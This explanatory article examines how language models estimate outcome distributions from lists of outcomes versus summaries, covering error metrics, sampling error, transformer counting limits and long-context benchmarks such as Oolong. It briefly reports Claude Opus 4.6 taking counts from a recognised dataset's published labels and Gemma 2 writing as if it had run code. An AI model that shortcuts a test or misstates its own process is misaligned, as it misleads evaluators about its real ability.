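# How well language models infer outcome distributions from in-context samples

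## What does it mean to infer a distribution from outcomes in a prompt, and how well could it be done?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, starting with a user's request, called the prompt. Training fixes the model's internal numbers, called weights, but the trained model can still adapt to what a prompt contains. Researchers call this in-context learning. One use of it is to estimate what could happen next, and how often, from a record of past outcomes in the prompt, such as delivery times or the gains and losses of a trading rule.

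The object to estimate is an outcome distribution: the possible results of an action or process, with the probability of each. Take an action that gains 1 unit with probability 0.99 and loses 200 units with probability 0.01. A prompt can convey this risk as a stated summary, which gives the probabilities outright: "This action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01." Or it can give a list of past outcomes, each of them one sample from the distribution:

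+1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, −200, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, …

The mean of the distribution is its long-run average, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01. Someone who repeats the action many times loses about one unit per try on average, even though 99 tries in 100 end in a gain. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here about 400, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 20. A tail probability is the chance of an outcome beyond some extreme value, such as the 0.01 chance of losing 100 or more. The rare loss makes the mean negative and accounts for 396 of the 400 units of variance, so an estimate that misses it would make a losing action look profitable and nearly free of risk.

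In most of the research, saying that a model infers this distribution is a claim only about its behaviour. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a device that outputs an estimate, and tests whether the estimate changes with the evidence as probability theory requires. It does not claim that the model carries out the calculation internally.

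### Scoring an estimate

A common score for a whole distribution is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the gain and 0.05 to the loss. Each probability is off by 0.04, so the distance is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. With only two outcomes, the distance always equals the absolute error in either probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

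Total variation distance counts a point of probability the same wherever it falls, so it can mislead when a rare outcome is disastrous. A model that gives the 1% loss a probability of zero is only 0.01 away from the truth, closer than the model that gave it 0.05, yet its estimate makes a losing action look like a sure gain. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, sums p × ln(p/q) over the outcomes, where p is the correct probability and q the estimate. It grows without limit as q approaches zero for an outcome that can happen. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose it because this penalises models that rule out a real possibility too early. They raise every estimate to at least one in a million so that the score stays finite. With that floor, an estimate of zero for the 1% loss scores about 0.082 and an estimate of 5% scores about 0.025, so the ranking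 reverses. Small total variation distances in experiments with rare outcomes therefore deserve some suspicion.

### Three ways to read a model's estimate

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number, called its stated estimate. Any model that produces text can supply one, but the number can change when the experimenter asks again. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which passage the model had written before answering. A single stated estimate is therefore only one sample of the model's possible answers, so careful experiments average over many.

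Stated estimates can also contradict each other. When Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related future events in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for the same probabilities in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one of 30. An experimenter who wants the chance of a gain and the chance of a loss should ask for both in the same conversation, or the two may not add up to 1.

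A second method uses the model's probabilities instead of the text it generates. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The experimenter ends the prompt with something like "The next outcome was a" and reads the probabilities of "gain" and "loss". If an outcome takes several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied. Some probability always goes to other continuations, so Gupta and colleagues divide by the total for the outcomes of interest. If "gain" has 0.60 and "loss" 0.02, the implied chance of a loss is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. The choice of rescaling matters. Some earlier work passed the probabilities through an exponential function before dividing, which would give 36% in this example. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so Gupta and colleagues only studied models with open weights.

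The third method is to offer the model the action and see whether it accepts. A chooser who cares only about the average outcome should accept when the chance of the loss is below 1/201, about 0.5%, because at that point the rare loss of 200 units cancels the steady gains on average. If such a chooser refuses, its estimate is above 0.5%, but a chooser that dislikes large losses might refuse at 0.1%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difficulty: a choice depends on beliefs about what will happen and on preferences over the results, and it is hard to justify assuming particular preferences for a language model.

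Varying the stakes of a bet helps narrow down a model's probability estimate. Smolin and Wilder offered bets that gain r units if an event occurs and lose one unit otherwise. A risk-neutral chooser takes such a bet when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), so the switching point is 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% for r values of 2, 4, 9 and 19. They then posed the same decisions as explicit probability thresholds and as costs of false alarms and misses. A model whose choices depended only on its estimate and the stakes would switch at the same point in all three versions.

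### Why the readings disagree

A gap between stated estimates and token probabilities is easiest to see when the prompt gives the distribution, so the model has nothing to infer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one letter per call. It output A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for descriptions. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 for each of eight different prompts that asked for one draw at a time.

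The token probabilities were already concentrated on one answer before sampling, and Jang and colleagues attribute much of this to instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a raw text predictor follow requests. In the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, the tuned model was a worse sampler than its untuned base. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the average distance rose from 0.236 before tuning to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three successive stages. Further training on ordinary text and code, without instructions, did not make Qwen 2.5 a worse sampler in this way. A plausible explanation is that tuning favours the best single answer to a request, so the probability of the token "gain" comes to reflect how suitable "gain" is as a reply more than how often gains occur.

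This matters a good deal when an action has a rare loss. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini strongly favoured the frequent outcomes when asked for one sample per prompt and rarely produced the rare ones. A researcher who estimated the chance of the 200-unit loss by counting such samples might conclude that the model had missed a risk it could state correctly.

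Other comparisons have found similar results, with exceptions. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests built from behavioural science, found that most general-purpose models match the spread of human answers better when asked to describe it than when sampled repeatedly, while models built to imitate human behaviour tend to match it better when sampled. In a simulated demand study, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the purchase probabilities a model stated differed markedly from those implied by its token probabilities when it made a choice. There is no general answer to which measure is better. Studies of how confident models are in their own answers have ranked the methods differently, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measurement procedure can change the ranking even when the answers stay the same.

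Stated estimates and choices agree more closely, at least in strong models. Yamin and colleagues asked models for diagnosis probabilities and, in separate conversations, for decisions about the same patients. If the stated probability had captured everything the model used, its decision would have added no information about the true diagnosis. It did add some, but only a little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers on each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then fitted a single hidden number per case to predict the answers. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models' choices rose and fell with a common underlying estimate, but the probability at which they switched decisions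 changed with the wording, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was posed as a bet.

To compare lists of outcomes with summaries, experimenters have to measure the model's estimate the same way for both. If they used the model's stated estimate for the summary and a token probability for the list, the difference between the two could come entirely from the method.

### What a list of outcomes can reveal

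Even a perfect reader cannot recover the true distribution from a short list of outcomes. An estimate varies from one list to another, and its standard error is the typical size of its miss. If the outcomes are independent and the distribution stays fixed, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of outcomes. In the running example, 100 outcomes give a standard error of 20/√100 = 2, which is twice the size of the mean. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the mean takes about 1,570 outcomes, which is roughly enough to say with some confidence that the action loses money on average.

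The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the event's probability and n is the number of outcomes. After 100 outcomes, the standard error is 0.05 for an event with probability 0.5, which is a tenth of the probability. For an event with probability 0.01, it is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of the probability would take 9,900 outcomes.

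Variance is harder to generalise about, because the precision of a sample variance depends on the shape of the distribution. For normal data (a bell curve), its relative standard error is about √(2/(n − 1)), or 14% for 100 outcomes and 32% for 20. The running example is far from normal, and a direct calculation gives a relative standard error of about 98% for 100 outcomes, seven times as large, because the sample variance depends heavily on how many losses happen to be in the list.

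The chance that 100 outcomes contain no loss at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is 0.366. More than a third of such lists consist of nothing but gains. The possibilities look like this:

| Losses in 100 outcomes | Chance of such a list | Average outcome | Standard deviation in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | −1.01 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 0.185 | −3.02 | 28.3 |
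| 3 | 0.061 | −5.03 | 34.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | −7.04 or lower | 39.6 or higher |

Suppose a gamble gains 1 with 99% probability and loses 200 with 1% probability, so its true average is −1.01. A list of 100 outcomes averages +1 with no losses, −1.01 with one, and −3.02 with two, so no list of this length has an average between +1 and −1.01. A careful reader would report a safe gain from a list with no losses, and about three times the true average loss from a list with two. A list needs at least 299 outcomes to have a 95% chance of including a loss, because its length n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

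An event that never appears in a sample may still be possible. If its probability is p, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. An event with a higher probability would have a more than 95% chance of appearing at least once, so 3/n is an upper bound on p at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this rule to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators also use it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect seen in none of a trial's n patients may still have a risk of up to 3/n.

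After 100 gains in a row, the chance of a loss could still be as high as 3%, which would make the action's mean outcome −5.03. This upper bound drops below the break-even probability of 1/201 only after about 600 gains without a loss, so a model that recommends the action after only 100 lacks enough evidence.

### The best estimate from the same outcomes

Testing a model requires a specific estimate to compare it with, which an upper bound doesn't provide. This estimate usually comes from Bayesian inference, which combines a prior (beliefs about a quantity before seeing the outcomes) with the outcomes to give a posterior (beliefs after seeing them).

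Let θ be the unknown probability of a loss, and suppose each outcome is a loss with this same probability, independently of the others. Statisticians call such a sequence a Bernoulli process. The probability of a particular list with k losses among n outcomes is

θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A convenient prior for θ is the Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by the probability of the list, and the exponents add:

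posterior ∝ θ^(α+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(β+n−k−1).

This is again a Beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n − k. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the posterior mean is (α + k)/(α + β + n), and this is also the probability that the next outcome is a loss. A uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, has α = β = 1, and the estimate becomes

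(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The prior has the same effect as adding imaginary outcomes to the list, one loss and one gain if the prior is uniform. The estimated chance of a loss is then 1/102, just under 1%, after a hundred gains and no losses, and 2/102, almost 2%, after a hundred outcomes that include one loss. Gupta and colleagues use this model as their standard of comparison for coin flips, where the unknown is the chance of heads.

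The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can change the decision when a rare event hasn't been observed. After 100 losses in 10,000 outcomes, the observed frequency is 1% and the uniform prior gives 1.01%. In the earlier list of 100 gains, the observed frequency of losses is zero, which makes the action worth +1 per try and favors accepting it. The uniform prior puts the probability of a loss at 0.98% and the action's value at −0.97, which favors refusing it. Another common prior, with α = β = ½, puts the probability of a loss at 0.50% and the action's value within a hundredth of zero, which makes the choice nearly indifferent. All three calculations are defensible, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for any of these answers unless the prompt specified which method to use.

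Researchers define the correct inference in two ways. Pournemat and colleagues ask for the observed proportions, which are the probabilities that make the data most likely and require no prior. Filbry and colleagues state the prior in the prompt, arguing that a rational posterior exists only relative to one. They invented eight protein classes and gave the model the prior, the rules linking each class to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. The model had to return a probability for each class. When they had to answer immediately, all five models tested strayed far from the exact posterior within a few experiments. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B, could also work through the problem in writing first. When they did, their divergence from the exact posterior was close to zero, however many experiments they had seen. So the ideal is attainable for small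 problems with an exact formula. However, the prompts supplied all the rules, and six results are much easier to keep track of than several hundred outcomes in a row.

### Sampling error, reading error and a fair comparison

The error in a model's estimate has two parts. Sampling error is the gap between the true distribution and the best estimate from the observed outcomes. It depends on chance and the length of the list, and improving the model cannot remove it. Reading error is the gap between that best estimate and the model's estimate. Suppose the true probability of a loss is 1%, and a list of 100 outcomes contains two losses. A model asked for the share of losses in the list answers 5%, but the best answer is 2%. One percentage point of the four-point error is sampling error, and the other three are reading error.

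Sampling error and the model's error in reporting the sample can also cancel. If the true loss rate is 1% but the list contains no losses, a model that says 1% of the listed outcomes were losses misreports the list but matches the true distribution. Under a uniform prior, the same answer would be very nearly right as the probability that the next outcome is a loss. Scoring only against the true distribution cannot distinguish a misreported list from a good prediction.

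A naive comparison of lists with summaries confuses sampling error with the model's inference error. Suppose one prompt states a 1% risk of loss and another lists 100 outcomes from the same action. The list will contain no losses 37% of the time, and then even a model that made no inference errors would answer the two prompts differently. Psychologists had the same problem when studying people, who choose differently when a risk is described to them than when they experience it. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) centred their explanation on sampling error. In *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) re-examined the effect, taking biased samples into account.

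A fair comparison between a list of outcomes and a summary uses a summary of exactly the outcomes in the list. For a list of 100 gains, the matching summary is "100 gains of 1, no losses", whatever the true risk of a loss. Both prompts then contain the same sampling error, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the model reads them. Pournemat and colleagues built their tests this way. One of their prompts describes 60 observations spread over 12 possible combinations of letters. One version of it gives the count for each combination, and the other lists the observations. The score compares the model's answer with the proportions in those observations. Because the models were sensitive to which label went with which count, the researchers also shuffled the counts among the combinations in ten ways and ran ten prompts for each.

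The list and the summary must also either both state the possible outcomes or both leave them out. From the words "no losses of 200", the model can infer that such a loss is possible, which it can't infer from a bare list of gains. Pournemat and colleagues open both versions with the same definition of what can occur. The order of the outcomes can matter too. In the Bernoulli model, the probability of a list depends only on k and n, so the counts keep all the information about θ. But if the risk may have changed over time, a run of recent losses is evidence that the counts omit. If the prompt doesn't say whether the risk is constant, the model has a reason to treat the list differently from the summary, and an experimenter could mistake that for a reading error.

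Numerical outcomes raise a further difficulty, because a mean and a standard deviation do not determine the probability of extreme values. The running example has a mean of −1.01, a standard deviation of 20 and a 1% chance of losing 100 or more. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance of a loss that large would be less than one in a million. A fair summary for a question about extreme losses has to include the number of outcomes beyond the threshold, or enough of the distribution to calculate it.

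## Are frequencies estimated as well from raw outcomes as from counts, and does length matter?

In the most direct test so far, run by Pournemat and colleagues in September 2025, a model's accuracy fell from nearly perfect with counts to 28% with raw observations. The gap widened as the lists of observations grew. However, the test covered only one narrow question about each list, so it is weaker evidence about probability estimates than it appears.

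### Counts against raw lists

Every prompt defined a few variables whose values were letters, so one outcome was a combination such as (A, C, E). There were 12, 27, 36 or 54 possible outcomes and five times as many observations (60, 135, 180 or 270). The models had to name the most frequent outcome, estimate the probability of every outcome, or generate new observations. Each task also had a conditional version, such as finding the most likely value of Z among observations where X is A. The models were told not to use code but could explain their reasoning before answering.

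The six models date from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

When the prompt gives counts, the task is mostly simple, because the most frequent outcome has the largest count and a probability is a count divided by the total. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini found the most frequent outcome at least 96% of the time, regardless of the number of outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B found it only 59% of the time with 12 outcomes and 21% with 54. All six models estimated the probabilities of whole outcomes well. The worst average total variation distance from the observed proportions was 0.02, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.0001 with 54 outcomes.

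Pournemat and colleagues gave raw observations only to the two strongest models, because the smaller ones consistently failed with them, and only asked for the most frequent outcome. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was as follows:

| Prompt | 12 outcomes | 27 outcomes | 36 outcomes | 54 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Raw observations | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
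| Raw observations, with code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Llama 3.3 70B did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on the raw lists. In the last row, GPT-4.1-mini could write and run Python to count the observations before answering, and its accuracy returned to the level it had when given counts. So it understood the question and could pick out the largest count, but it couldn't count reliably without Python.

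### What the accuracy score measures

In the counts Pournemat and colleagues used, the most frequent outcome was only two observations ahead of the second most frequent at all four sizes: 10 against 8 with 12 or 27 outcomes, and 15 against 13 with 36 or 54. A miscount of two or three can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Suppose a model reads the 270-observation list correctly except that it attributes two of the winner's 15 appearances to the runner-up. It then counts 13 for the true winner and 15 for the runner-up, so it answers wrongly and scores zero. But its estimated distribution is off by a total variation distance of only 2/270, or about 0.007. The same error in the 60-observation list gives a distance of 0.033, so the model did better on the longer list when judged by its probabilities.

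The 28% is also far above chance, which is about 2% with 54 outcomes. A model that had narrowed the answer down to three or four leading outcomes and then guessed would score about as well. The score therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini had a good or poor estimate of how common each outcome was, and Pournemat and colleagues ran the probability and generation tasks from counts only. A direct test would ask the model for the probability of every outcome from the raw list and measure how far its answers are from the observed proportions.

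The score also doesn't measure whether a model accounts for rare outcomes. In the running example, the most frequent outcome is obviously the gain of 1 unit, so a model could get that right on every list while missing every loss.

In the main experiment, lists with more possible outcomes were also longer. To separate the two effects, Pournemat and colleagues kept the number of possible outcomes at 12 and increased the number of observations. Accuracy still fell for both models, so length alone lowers accuracy. They don't report how the most frequent outcome's lead changed as these lists grew. If all the counts grew in proportion, the lead grew too, and the models got worse at a question that should have become easier.

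The names of the outcomes also matter. Pournemat and colleagues replaced the letters with labels from ten categories, including fruits, car brands and US states, in prompts that gave counts for 54 outcomes. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy barely changed, Llama 3.3 70B's varied moderately, and Qwen 2.5 7B's dropped sharply in some categories. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that counting accuracy depends on what kind of items are listed, even when the lists have clear separators and no duplicates. Results with letters may therefore not carry over exactly to "gain" and "loss".

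### Why counting a long list is hard for a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a row of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the rest of the text. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this averaging makes easy and hard.

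Suppose a layer represents each loss as 1 and each gain as 0, and attends equally to every outcome. Its average over a list with k losses among n outcomes is k/n. Repeating the list doubles the number of losses but leaves the average unchanged, so the layer can't recover the count without some marker of position. Real models do mark positions, which makes counting possible but requires an extra step. Yehudai and colleagues point out that proportions avoid this particular difficulty. This is encouraging for frequency estimates, because the average is already the frequency, but it has to be precise. To distinguish 15 appearances in 270 from 13, a model needs to resolve a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

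Attention could also count by attending only to the matching items. With k matches, each gets a weight of about 1/k, which later parts of the network must convert back into k. This gets harder as k grows because the weights get closer together. 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009, while 1/100 and 1/101 differ by 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network doing this conversion must grow in proportion to the longest list it has to handle, so a model of fixed size can only count this way up to some list length.

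The number of different tokens can also be a limit. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own independent direction, and the average works as a complete histogram. With a larger vocabulary, the directions overlap and the tokens interfere with each other. This probably isn't what stopped GPT-4.1-mini, since a dozen letters fit easily into the vectors of a modern model. Pournemat's outcomes are complicated in a different way because they are combinations of letters. Knowing how often A, C and E each occur doesn't reveal how often they occur together, so the model has to assemble each combination before it can count it.

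People usually count by adding one at a time. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a transformer can't do this for long in a single pass because each layer allows one sequential step and the number of layers is fixed. Written reasoning gets around this limit in principle, because the model can write down a running total and continue from it.

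Experiments agree with the theory that length is a problem. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 50 items, and the models' errors rose sharply on longer lists. They also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. Errors rose with length in all four, but much less in Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini than in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Qwen and Phi had been trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic data. Step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem for Gemma 2, which sometimes added items that weren't in the list or wrote as if it had run code.

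### How far can newer models count?

Most models can now count the items in a short list accurately. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items, and accuracy was 78% at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

For longer lists, the broadest evidence comes from Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were, without tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Some of the individual results are:

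| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |

Small differences between models mean little, since repeating the whole test can change a model's counting capacity by 20 to 30%. Capacities still vary widely between models, and newer models don't always have higher ones. Typically, a model is almost always right up to its limit, then its accuracy drops sharply over a narrow range of counts. Changing the item or the separator can also move the limit several-fold. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 items separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs.

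GPT-4.1-mini's capacity of 41 may not explain its poor results on Pournemat's lists of 60 to 270 observations, because no single outcome in those lists appeared more than 15 times. But mixed lists are harder than uniform ones. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models on lists where the target item was scattered among others, and the models gave the exact count only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform lists.

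Part of the difficulty is in reporting the count, since a model can answer wrongly while its internal activity still carries information about the right number. In the same six models, Dai and Fan could predict the running count from internal activity in early layers, and a weakened signal remained past the length at which the models' answers failed. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found something similar on lists of 3 to 15 common words. A simple readout of Qwen 2.5 32B's internal activity recovered the length at least 75% of the time at every length, while the model's own answers were right at most 25% of the time at three of the odd lengths.

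Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* that written reasoning improves accuracy. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of ordinary text and compared 12 pairs of models or settings, with and without reasoning. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and zero for 20. Across all record counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

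Shan and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B work internally with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, attention spreads over all the records, and the signals for neighbouring counts overlap. With reasoning, the model lists the records one by one, and attention moves along with the list. A simple classifier could tell with 98% accuracy how many items Qwen3 8B had listed, using the model's internal state after each item. The corresponding accuracy without reasoning was 46%.

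By contrast, Dai and Fan found a median change of zero in counting capacity across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, although reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens in the median case. They suggest that notes only help when they refer to something the model can find again. Shan's records were distinct, so a model could write one down and look for the next. In a row of identical items, the note "I have counted 40" doesn't identify the 41st. A list of gains written as +1, +1, +1 is much closer to Dai and Fan's task than to Shan's, and by this argument reasoning would help more if each outcome had a date or a number next to it.

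Longer passages also make counting less accurate in reasoning mode. With 5 records to count, Gemma 4 E4B was always right in passages of 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time at 20,000. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of an exact count as (1 − γ)ᴺ, where each of N steps fails independently with probability γ. If γ is 1%, that chance is 95% for 5 records and 37% for 100. With 100 records, the model would still find 99 on average, so it can estimate the frequency very well even with an exact-count score of 37%.

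When losses are rare, missing even one changes the estimated share substantially. Suppose a list of 400 outcomes contains three losses, so the correct share is 0.75%. A model that finds all three but estimates the list's length as 300 answers 1%. Such length errors do occur. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. A model that gets the length right but misses one loss answers 0.5%. Both answers are off by a quarter of a percentage point, but in opposite directions. The direction matters in the running example because the action roughly breaks even at 0.5%.

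### Aggregation over very long contexts

A real record of outcomes may run to thousands of entries. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on most of a long text. Its synthetic half joins short items from classification datasets, such as messages that are or aren't spam. The model must classify the items, then answer questions about the totals, such as which label is most common, how many items have it, or whether its share changed after some date. Most models score below 50% at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

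In one version of the test, the prompt gives the correct label for every item, so the model only has to count and compare, much as it would with a raw list of outcomes. Providing the labels raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The gains were no larger on longer inputs, so classification mistakes can't explain why performance falls with length. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that aggregation is the bottleneck.

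Oolong is stricter than a test of frequencies would be, because it multiplies the score for a numerical answer by 0.75 for every unit of error. If the right answer is 210 items out of 1,000 and the model answers 200, it scores about 0.06 out of 1, although its estimate of the share is off by only one percentage point. Low scores on these questions show that models can't produce exact totals, but they don't show how inaccurate the models' proportions are.

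Newer models have the same decline. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 Oolong documents of increasing length, with moderate reasoning and the whole document in the prompt. The model scored 0.72 at 10,000 tokens, 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.48 at 320,000. There were only 30 questions per length, so each score could easily be off by 0.1, but the overall fall is larger. On RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests finding planted facts, the same model stayed at about 0.95 from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. A model that can find any one entry in a long record may therefore still estimate poorly from the whole record.

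Reasoning models also fail on Oolong by not answering. On the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of its reasoning allowance in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 45%. DeepSeek R1 did worse than a random baseline, often because it tried to label every item and never finished. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano on short inputs but made little difference above 64,000 tokens.

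Splitting up the work does help. Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen 3.6 35B, to divide a document among copies of itself that each receive at most 8,000 tokens, and it roughly matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. Code also helps, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-5 with the full text in its prompt, 72% for a coding agent built on GPT-5, and 81% for a system in which agents delegate to other agents. Such scores could be somewhat inflated. *LCM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the public dataset behind an Oolong question and took the count from its published labels. *LCM* excluded those answers from its results.

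### When a longer list gives a worse estimate

Longer lists reduce sampling error but can increase reading error. If reading error grows fast enough, adding outcomes beyond a certain length makes the estimate worse. The following numbers are invented for illustration, since none of the experiments above measures how the error in a stated probability grows with length.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%, and a model's estimate falls short of the observed share by 0.02 percentage points for every outcome in the list. That is 2 points at 100 outcomes and 8 points at 400. The sampling error is √(0.2 × 0.8/n). Because the shortfall is the same for every list of a given length, the typical total error is the square root of the sum of the two squares:

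| Outcomes in the list | Sampling error (points) | Reading error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 126 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The total error is smallest at about 126 outcomes. At 400 it is slightly larger than at 25, despite 16 times as much data. A model given the counts for the same 400 outcomes would have an error of only 2 points if it read them correctly.

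In general, if p is the event's probability and the shortfall is b per outcome, the squared error is p(1 − p)/n + b²n². Setting its derivative to zero gives the best length:

n = (p(1 − p)/(2b²))^(1/3).

A model that reads lists of outcomes more accurately should be given a longer list. Halving b, for example, raises the best length from 126 outcomes to 200. Rare events also need longer lists. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the probability, the best length for a 1% event is about 367 outcomes, and the typical error at that length is still 0.64 percentage points, nearly two thirds of the probability.

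The minimum exists only if reading error keeps growing with the length of the list. If it levelled off, more outcomes would always help, though by less and less. Splitting the list is another way to limit reading error. Four separate lists of 100 would each have a reading error of 2 points, and averaging the four estimates would reduce the sampling error to 2 points, for a total error of 2.8. Whether real models have such a minimum has to be tested, and the answer also matters for risky-choice experiments that compare histories of 20 and 100 outcomes.

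### Where a summary does not help

A model given counts doesn't have to tally the outcomes, but it may still have to calculate with them. In Pournemat's conditional tasks, it had to pick out the relevant counts, add them up and divide. With 54 outcomes, the average distance from the correct conditional probabilities was 0.016 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.084 for both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.198 for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this error seems to come from uncertainty about the procedure, since the distances for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.004 and 0.003 when the prompt included one smaller problem with a worked solution.

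Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, report a case in which a summary did not help. They gave nine models 100 numbers, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as a forecasting system's estimates of the risk of a flood, a cancer or some other event. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The score, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses.

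Given the raw numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and no other model scored above 0.78. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then also gave the models the true mode (the peak of the distribution the numbers were drawn from) and its "prior sample size", a measure of how concentrated the distribution was. This improved neither score for any model, but it made the answers depend less on the topic. The researchers conclude that the models' problem is choosing the words rather than extracting statistics from the list.

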